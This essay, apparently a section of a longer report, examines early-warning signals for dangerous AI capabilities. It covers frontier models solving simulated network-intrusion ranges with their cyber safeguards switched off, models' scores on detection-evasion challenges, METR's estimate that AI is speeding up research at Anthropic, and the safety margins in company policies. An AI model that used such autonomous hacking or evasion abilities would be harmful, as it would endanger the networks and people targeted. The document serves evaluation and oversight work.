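Mythos Preview also stood out on general tests. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* takes its title from a calculation based on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Anthropic had fitted two straight lines to its models' scores, joined at the release of a chosen model. With the join at Opus 4.6, the rate of improvement rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Two months at the new rate equals 8.6 months at the old one.

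The answer depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Old rate, points a year | New rate | Progress in two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines joined at Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 8.6 months |
| Lines joined at Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 3.7 months |
| Difference between the two scores on the chart, about 8 points | 15.7 | 48 | 6 months |

The first method gives the highest figure because it bases the whole new trend on one model. It also implies a gain of about 11 points in two months, while the essay estimates only seven or eight from Anthropic's charts. The difference may arise because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through Opus 4.6's score. The estimate of six months seems the most defensible, since it doesn't depend on where the two trends are assumed to meet. Anthropic's later figures roughly agree with it, placing Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about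 five months early.

Anthropic announced its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the old trend, within the margin of error. The essay's author concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, perhaps because it belonged to a new tier of larger models. If so, anyone who had extrapolated the steeper line would have raised a false alarm about the pace of general progress. But Opus 4.7 is limited evidence for this because it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it doesn't show how fast the best models were improving.

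The outlier explanation fits less well in cybersecurity, because a competitor made a similar jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also beat the AI Security Institute's earlier trend and finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI reported in June that skeptics were citing GPT-5.5 as a reason to worry less, since it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its release had not led to a catastrophe. That is a fair point about immediate harm, but GPT-5.5's results also mean that the ability was no longer confined to one company. In May the Institute could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the earlier trend or part of a faster one.

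### From never to always on a hardened network

The next signs, from July to September, were mixed. Irregular, a company that tests models' attack skills, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 7 of 11 long scenarios but only 19 of 197 challenges in a harder set, and that it had clear limitations against hardened targets.

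In early August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. A model can qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI delayed the release. But in September Irregular's independent assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets."

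On December 1 the Institute published its results for Zero Energy, its hardest network so far. Earlier networks had a weak route that the designers had planted for models to find. Zero Energy had none, and it had stronger security controls. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
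|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of a reliable ability. If the true success rate were below 78%, a streak like that would happen less than one time in 20.

Several test conditions favored the models. The Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with them. Zero Energy had automated defenses, but no security team was watching and responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the Institute intended. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The next version of the test will separate breaking in from moving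 around inside.

These conditions limit what the result implies about real companies, but they probably don't explain the difference between the models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) treats the result as a sign of rapid progress since April. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might still have succeeded with more time or different prompts, so its failure on every attempt is less conclusive than success on every attempt.

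Irregular's September finding may also be compatible with the Institute's, since "hardened" can describe very different targets and the setup error made Zero Energy easier. For planning, though, OpenAI's August precaution was the better guide, and it came almost four months before the Institute's report.

The Institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time anyone used it. Henry de Zoete, the Institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched the model on November 17. The test therefore gave the British government at most a week's notice of the release, and the public read about the test two weeks afterwards.

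### Time left before the ability spreads

A late warning can still be useful if the developer controls who gets the model. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and started an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol while it held back GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI later launched Astra with tighter safeguards, and only approved security users can get a version that refuses fewer requests.

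This protection lasts until attackers can get a similar model without going through its developer. The clearest deadline is the release of a similar open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove, and The Decoder reports that these models are much cheaper to use.

In July the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, estimated six to seven months. He used a capability index built from cyber tests, on which the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as high as closed models had half a year earlier. The estimates overlap, so they don't show whether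 the lag has changed since July.

Adding these lags to the dates of the test results gives a rough idea of when open-weight models might catch up:

| Ability | First shown by a closed model | With Epoch AI's lag | With the Institute's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing The Last Ones | April 2026 | October to November 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| Completing Zero Energy | November 2026 | May to June 2027 | March to June 2027 |

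If GPT-6 Astra could already have completed Zero Energy in August, when OpenAI first warned about it, the dates in the second row would be three months earlier. The listed dates could also be too early, because matching a score on short cyber tests doesn't guarantee that a model can complete a long attack.

Restricting Mythos does not stop its capabilities from spreading, but half a year is useful if defenders can fix most of the serious weaknesses in that time. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in arguing, in a security newsletter in June, that progress in open-weight models made the debate over restriction moot.

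### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders found many weaknesses. By mid-November, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year. The Linux kernel project also patched over a thousand in a month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

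In some places, repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix, though the list may lag behind the actual repairs. Incident responders are also under strain. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious disclosures that led people to call the month "Black October."

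A published fix can help attackers before users receive it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. For these flaws, defenders had to act in the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which the six-month lag does not extend.

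The main evidence against alarm is that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic. This suggests that the surge comes mostly from defenders finding flaws that nobody was attacking. But the total has doubled, so at 1.4% the number of exploited flaws would have risen from under 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 by mid-November 2026. The share could still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. It also doesn't measure how many organizations each flaw exposes to attack.

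In June, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries, which include the United States and Britain, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was still waiting for a matching rise in exploitation.

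Three weeks later the same agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers were combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." Through such resellers, attackers can get access to closed models before an open-weight model matches them.

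The rise in attacks began in September, which fits the forecast that open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November. It doesn't confirm the forecast, because the attacks the agency described were much less advanced than the simulated ones. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary precautions would have prevented nearly all of them. The Five Eyes warning still looks broadly right about the timescale. Even real incidents were a slow signal, since the agency took until late November to report the rise.

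### Scoring partial progress

Zero Energy shows the problem with using a complete attack as the warning sign. When a model succeeds every time, there is little doubt that it can carry out the attack under the test conditions, but the warning comes only after the model has the ability. A score of zero doesn't show how close a model is to succeeding, because all-or-nothing marking ignores partial progress. This is also why such marking can make an ability seem to emerge suddenly.

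Evaluators can get more notice by scoring partial progress, such as the number of steps completed, which The Last Ones counted, or the amount of help needed. A single partial score gives only as much notice as the time between that model and the next, which can be very short. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and was worried about Astra by early August. Scores from several generations of models would give a longer warning, but the test has to exist before the first of those models, and Zero Energy did not exist that early.

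Scores on single skills can also make a large change look small. On Irregular's short challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. If an attack needed 30 such successes in a row, a model with an 85% success rate would complete it less than 1% of the time. For such an attack, the last 15 points matter most, so an evaluator who saw a score of 85% might have underestimated how much improvement was still to come.

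Evasion is probably the skill to watch next. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52% of its evasion challenges, hardly more than the 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even as its other scores rose. Zero Energy didn't test this skill properly because no security team was watching. The National Cyber Security Centre finds that current AI-driven attacks are easy to detect, but warns that later tools may be built for stealth. A rise in evasion scores would therefore be an earlier sign of danger to well-monitored networks than a complete attack on such a network, provided evaluators measure evasion on each new model before release.

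## Automated AI research: measuring acceleration inside a company

An AI system that speeds up AI research may not be able to hurt anyone itself, but it makes every dangerous capability arrive sooner. Warnings that would have left enough time to respond at the old pace of progress then come too late.

Suppose a model completes half the steps of a simulated attack, and evaluators estimate from past progress that a model will be able to complete all of them twelve months later. A safeguard that takes nine months to build would be ready three months early. If progress becomes twice as fast on the day of the estimate, those twelve months of progress take six, and the safeguard is three months late.

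| Pace of progress after the warning | Lead time | Nine-month safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 months | 3 months early |
| Twice as fast from the first day | 6 months | 3 months late |
| Twice as fast after four months | 8 months | 1 month late |
| Doubling every six months | 7.5 months | 1.5 months late |

AI can also shorten some response times, for example by helping engineers write filters or fix software flaws. It speeds up legislatures much less, so governments are likely to lose the most time.

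### What METR found at Anthropic

METR got an unusually close look at how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. For eleven weeks from mid-August 2026, the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR employees worked inside the company and interviewed staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and the test scores of unreleased models, as well as forecasts for a future model. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

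On November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's capability index:

| Basis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
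| AECI, other reasonable ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI's contribution would equal 80% of the old pace if the pace has doubled, but only about a third of the old pace if the true multiple is 1.4.

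METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that this might change soon.

Readers can't check most of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern because publishing better training methods could shorten lead times. Even full publication might not have settled the question, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

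METR took no payment from Anthropic but depended on the company's cooperation. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Capability scores

An index like AECI has the advantage of using test results instead of opinions. But Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of the tests, which makes further progress hard to measure. The tests also favor tasks with clear answers, whereas much of AI research is deciding which question to ask.

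The size of the speedup also depends on the earlier scores. METR suggests that Anthropic's older figures may have been too low. That would make the recent rise look steeper and help explain why the multiple falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR also suggests that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the opposite possibility that Anthropic optimizes more heavily for the tests it uses internally, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones.

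Outsiders also have fewer data points. From the released models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued as before. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this argument fails once the chart includes Anthropic's internal models. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated multiple from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

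### Staff productivity

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is quick, but people judge this poorly. In METR's early 2025 experiment, software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). When METR tried to update this result, lower pay changed which developers took part, and METR could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR thought developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026, but had only very weak evidence of how much.

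AI can also speed up people's work by more than it raises the work's value. METR (2026) gives the example of people who use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that would not have been worth doing without it.

In April 2026 Anthropic cited a fourfold gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict reading of that figure, in which Anthropic would be as happy keeping its AI assistance as losing all of it and having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely.

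Even a true fourfold gain would not make AI progress four times as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive researchers must be for overall progress to double. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. (This range fits a history in which methods supplied between half and two-thirds of progress.) Cotra widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup is uncertain.
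2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same compute, researchers' effective work has to rise 4- to 9-fold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes still more work, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

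Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. The match only weakly supports either number, because the answer is very sensitive to the second step. Tripling the rate of discovery takes about 5 times the work if research depends more on people than on experiments, with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of one half each, and about 39 times the work if those exponents are reversed.

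### The share of work that AI does

According to Anthropic's June figures, reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted, and a typical engineer added eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Code is easy to count, but the amount written is a weak measure of research speed. If a researcher spends 30% of the week writing code and AI reduces that to zero, the researcher can do only 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much work. The share of code written by Claude is also a poor guide to future progress because it can't rise much further, even if the models get much better.

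Tests of whether a model can substitute for a researcher bear more directly on acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August risk report gives scores on such a measure of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, and 62.8% for an unreleased model. Here too, the clearest sign of progress came from a model that outsiders couldn't use.

Anthropic published other internal results in June. Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. In another test, models rewrote training code to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware cautions that nobody had audited these figures, which came out days after Anthropic filed to go public. The figures show that models were quickly getting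 better at parts of AI research, but not how much the research as a whole had sped up.

By September Anthropic was publishing an estimate of the overall speedup. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic put it at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Judging whether a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had relied on much weaker evidence. Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous research, so the company based its judgment of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what went wrong.

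The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 40% or 1%. The survey also referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged low answers.

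Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers suggested low risk. Anthropic then stated that no participant thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said that it didn't. METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing answer as a "no."

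METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mostly because the model had been public for months with no credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. Outsiders can't rely on that kind of evidence for a model a company keeps to itself. METR's review, published in May, did not cover the much more capable Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month earlier.

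Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses a direct measure of acceleration. As Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. This definition answers METR's objection, but it requires a precise measurement, because an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the rate of progress has doubled.

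Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra interprets the evidence as showing that it already had.

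### A one-off gain from reinforcement learning

Anthropic's scores may have started rising faster for a different reason, if nostalgebraist is right that the company was catching up with OpenAI on large-scale reinforcement learning. This would also help explain why the speedup looks smaller when METR includes all developers. OpenAI's progress had already sped up in 2024, so most of its faster progress falls within METR's earlier comparison period and raises the baseline pace. METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing its total compute any faster.

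METR also thinks that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025, but it disagrees about what has kept progress fast since then. The material Anthropic redacted includes METR's evidence on that point.

A one-off gain should eventually run out. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, predicted that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. Growth had not slowed by November, when METR's doubling time of 3.6 months still implied a tenfold increase per year. This is slight evidence against a one-off gain, but the forecast also covers 2027.

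### Whether faster progress feeds on itself

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people draw from METR's findings. He sees strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until AI is far beyond human ability.

The second depends on a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Suppose a 10% improvement leads to a further improvement of 5%, that one to 2.5%, and so on. The gains add up to about 20% and then stop. If the 10% leads to 12% instead, each round is larger than the last. Davidson considers how much METR's findings should change estimates of each link in the loop, with the amount of compute held fixed:

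| Link | Davidson's revised view |
|---|---|
| More capable AI provides more research labor | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labor increases total research effort | Slightly stronger |
| More research effort makes AI more capable | A bit stronger |

The main doubt is about the middle link, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and extra labor might achieve little without more compute. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the most extreme version of this view. But compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and a twofold speedup is too small to test that. Some new methods may also work only at larger scales, which a company couldn't reach with fixed compute.

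Even if AI did not cause Anthropic's speedup, the speedup would strengthen the last link unless hiring or compute for experiments had surged. Faster progress without much more research effort means that each unit of effort produced more than before. Davidson concludes that the evidence "could still go either way," but adds that automating research would make progress much faster even if progress did not keep accelerating.

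### How forecasters responded

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one member's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

Five days after METR's assessment came out, "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (AI Futures Project, November 2026) sharply shortened the group's forecasts. Every author now thinks that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at nearly everything before 2028. These forecasts assume no major deliberate slowdown, and Anthropic has since announced that it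 is delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat later forecast, putting the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under." Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027, which he considers only a possibility, and he advises against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen that soon.

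Mowshowitz also argues that forecasters should have updated months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same trend. But companies have a commercial interest in such claims, so it was reasonable to give more weight to an outside evaluator. The new forecasts, though, draw heavily on one assessment of one company, so their agreement adds little independent support for that assessment.

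### How late the public evidence comes

Someone who watched only Anthropic's capability scores would need months to notice that the pace of progress had doubled. The scores had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so doubling the pace would add another 13.6 points a year. After five months, the scores would be about 5.8 points above the old trend, which is how far Mythos Preview alone stood above it. Until then, an observer could reasonably attribute the gap to one unusual model. In those five months, the company would have made as much progress as it previously made in ten.

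Disclosure adds further delay. The public learned on November 5 that the models Anthropic had on July 15 might already have crossed its early warning threshold. If the pace of progress had doubled, this delay of almost four months would equal more than seven months of progress at the old pace.

METR's review of the February report recommended that Anthropic publish indicators that change earlier, such as the efficiency of its methods over time and its research spending. Anthropic later redacted efficiency figures, among other information. Governments could see the evidence without giving it to competitors, and Mowshowitz endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it.

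## Company thresholds set with a safety margin

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI try to get early warning from a stronger signal than training compute. They test for the dangerous ability itself and respond when a model reaches a level below the dangerous one. The gap between the two levels is the safety margin, and the companies aim to test often enough that no model can cross it between tests.

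*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of 12 companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Most of the companies describe dangerous levels of ability and compare test results with those levels. The amount of warning this gives depends on the size of the safety margin and the time between tests.

### How wide the margin has to be

Suppose an ability doubles every four months and a company tests its models every six months. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alarm level in January and the company doesn't test again until July. By then the ability has grown by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. If the safety margin between the alarm level and the dangerous level is smaller than that, a model can reach the dangerous level before the next test.

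The margin also has to allow for poor elicitation. If testers bring out only half the ability that a determined user could, the model is already twice as capable as it looks, and the margin has to be 5.7-fold. The margin also has to cover the time it takes to build safeguards after the alarm. If tests are T months apart, the response takes R months, capability doubles every D months, and the model is e times as capable as it looks, the margin needed is e·2^((T + R)/D).

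| Doubling time | Time between tests | Response time | Elicitation shortfall | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | None | None | 2.8-fold |
| 4 months | 6 months | None | 2-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 4 months | 6 months | 3 months | 2-fold | 9.5-fold |
| 4 months | 3 months | 3 months | 2-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 8 months | 6 months | 3 months | 2-fold | 4.4-fold |

A company that is willing to hold a model back can leave the response time out of its safety margin, because it can wait until the safeguards are ready. Including the response time makes the margin very wide. At a four-month doubling time, a 9.5-fold margin equals 13 months of progress, so the company might build safeguards a year before it needs them.

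The size of the margin also depends on a forecast of how fast the ability will grow. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that models' time horizon on cyber tasks doubled every eight months. At that rate, a company testing every six months would need only a 1.7-fold margin. By February the Institute had adopted a doubling time of 4.7 months, at which a model would cross that margin in three and a half months. Claude Mythos Preview then completed every task that the Institute estimated at eight hours or more, about six months after a model with a 16-minute horizon. If the time estimates for those few tasks are roughly right, the horizon rose 30-fold, more than any company would have allowed for.

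### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a sixfold buffer and a three-month limit between rounds of tests, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic also tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more operations. If a model that passed could grow sixfold before becoming dangerous, growing fourfold before the next test would still leave a factor of 1.5 for errors.

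After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed these rules. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and some of the tests lacked basic elicitation techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

The missing buffer matters more than the three days, in which an ability that doubles every four months grows less than 2%. To know that a model is a factor of six away from danger, a company has to predict the test results of a larger model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic said it could not do this with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later.

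Anthropic then removed the number:

| Version | Margin | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Sixfold | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months |
| October 2024 | No number; Anthropic must show that a model is far enough below the threshold | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of improvements after training |
| July 2026 | None | A report on risks every three to six months |

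Anthropic explained that the three-month interval had led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. This is a fair point, because poor elicitation uses up the safety margin just as delay does. If ability doubles every four months, waiting six months instead of three lets it grow by a further factor of 1.7. The longer interval is still safer if the extra time lets testers bring out more than 1.7 times as much ability.

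A safety margin can work without a number if the company has the burden of proof. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its ordinary protections only for models "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough away, so it activated stronger protections.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The current version, dated July 8, 2026, commits Anthropic to delaying only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It also recommends measures for the whole industry at each threshold, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

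The current policy keeps the thresholds and the protections already in place. It also requires an extra analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These rules replace the old intervals for running tests with deadlines for publishing an assessment.

The old numbers would be harder to rely on by now in any case. The current policy uses ninefold annual growth in effective compute as an illustration of normal progress. At that pace, effective compute grows threefold in six months, well within a sixfold buffer. If progress doubled in speed, it would grow ninefold in six months and exceed the buffer. The rule requiring a test after fourfold growth would have triggered one before then, but only if Anthropic had kept its estimate of effective compute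 up to date.

### Google's alert thresholds and OpenAI's two levels

In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a Critical Capability Level, where it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in its April 17, 2026 version, still takes this approach. Its alert thresholds are meant to flag that a critical level "may be reached before a critical capability assessment is conducted again."

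That wording ties the margin directly to the time between assessments but gives no figure for either. Google makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It makes another for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and Google believes the change could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds if models are improving too quickly for its "safety buffer" to be wide enough.

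If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, Google may also update the threshold. This is a sensible response to a false alarm, but outsiders could not tell it apart from raising the threshold for convenience unless Google published the old and new values and the test results.

Google treats elicitation differently for AI research than for misuse. Tests for misuse have to be conservative because attackers may work harder than Google's testers to get dangerous help out of a model. Google doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than it does at using AI for AI research, so there it may also rely on how much its models are speeding up its own work. The elicitation shortfall should be smaller in this case, but measuring a speedup is difficult, as METR found at Anthropic.

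The April version also added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that may appear below the critical levels. So far, these levels exist for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for AI research and misalignment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate weapons assessments for the critical and tracked levels. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little external accountability.

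OpenAI has two levels, High (such as helping a novice cause severe biological harm) and Critical (such as carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target). A High rating gives some warning that Critical may be next, but the distance between them is not measured.

In practice, OpenAI's margin has come from treating a model as dangerous when the company can't rule the danger out, as it did with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and Astra in August 2026. Cruder tests make such a margin wider, because a company that can rule out very little has to take precautions early. This gives the company a reason to build better tests. But it also decides what counts as ruling out a danger, and the precautions cost it money.

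### Tripwires and the skills beneath them

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) tried to give better reasons for choosing particular thresholds. If a model has a tripwire capability, the company must have particular safeguards in place, or delay the model until they are ready. Karnofsky noted that companies had published lists of these capabilities without explaining how they chose them. The wording was also vague. For example, OpenAI's framework at the time referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" for people with basic training, which could describe a wide range of abilities.

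He proposed that a good tripwire should meet five conditions:

- There is a plausible way for the capability to cause harm.
- The safeguards against it are hard to build. (If they are quick and cheap, a company can just add them as soon as the risk seems possible.)
- Without them, there is a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a test.
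- The capability might arrive fairly soon.

His six candidates include advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic biological weapon, greatly speeding up the discovery of new software flaws, and automating AI research.

Each tripwire comes with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within about a year. For biological weapons, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making one. Limit evals are slow and expensive, so evaluators first use cheaper tests that any model capable of passing the limit eval must also be able to pass. Failing a cheaper test is good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A model that passes the limit eval may still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test remains to show it. Karnofsky thinks the company should then act as if the danger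 may well be real.

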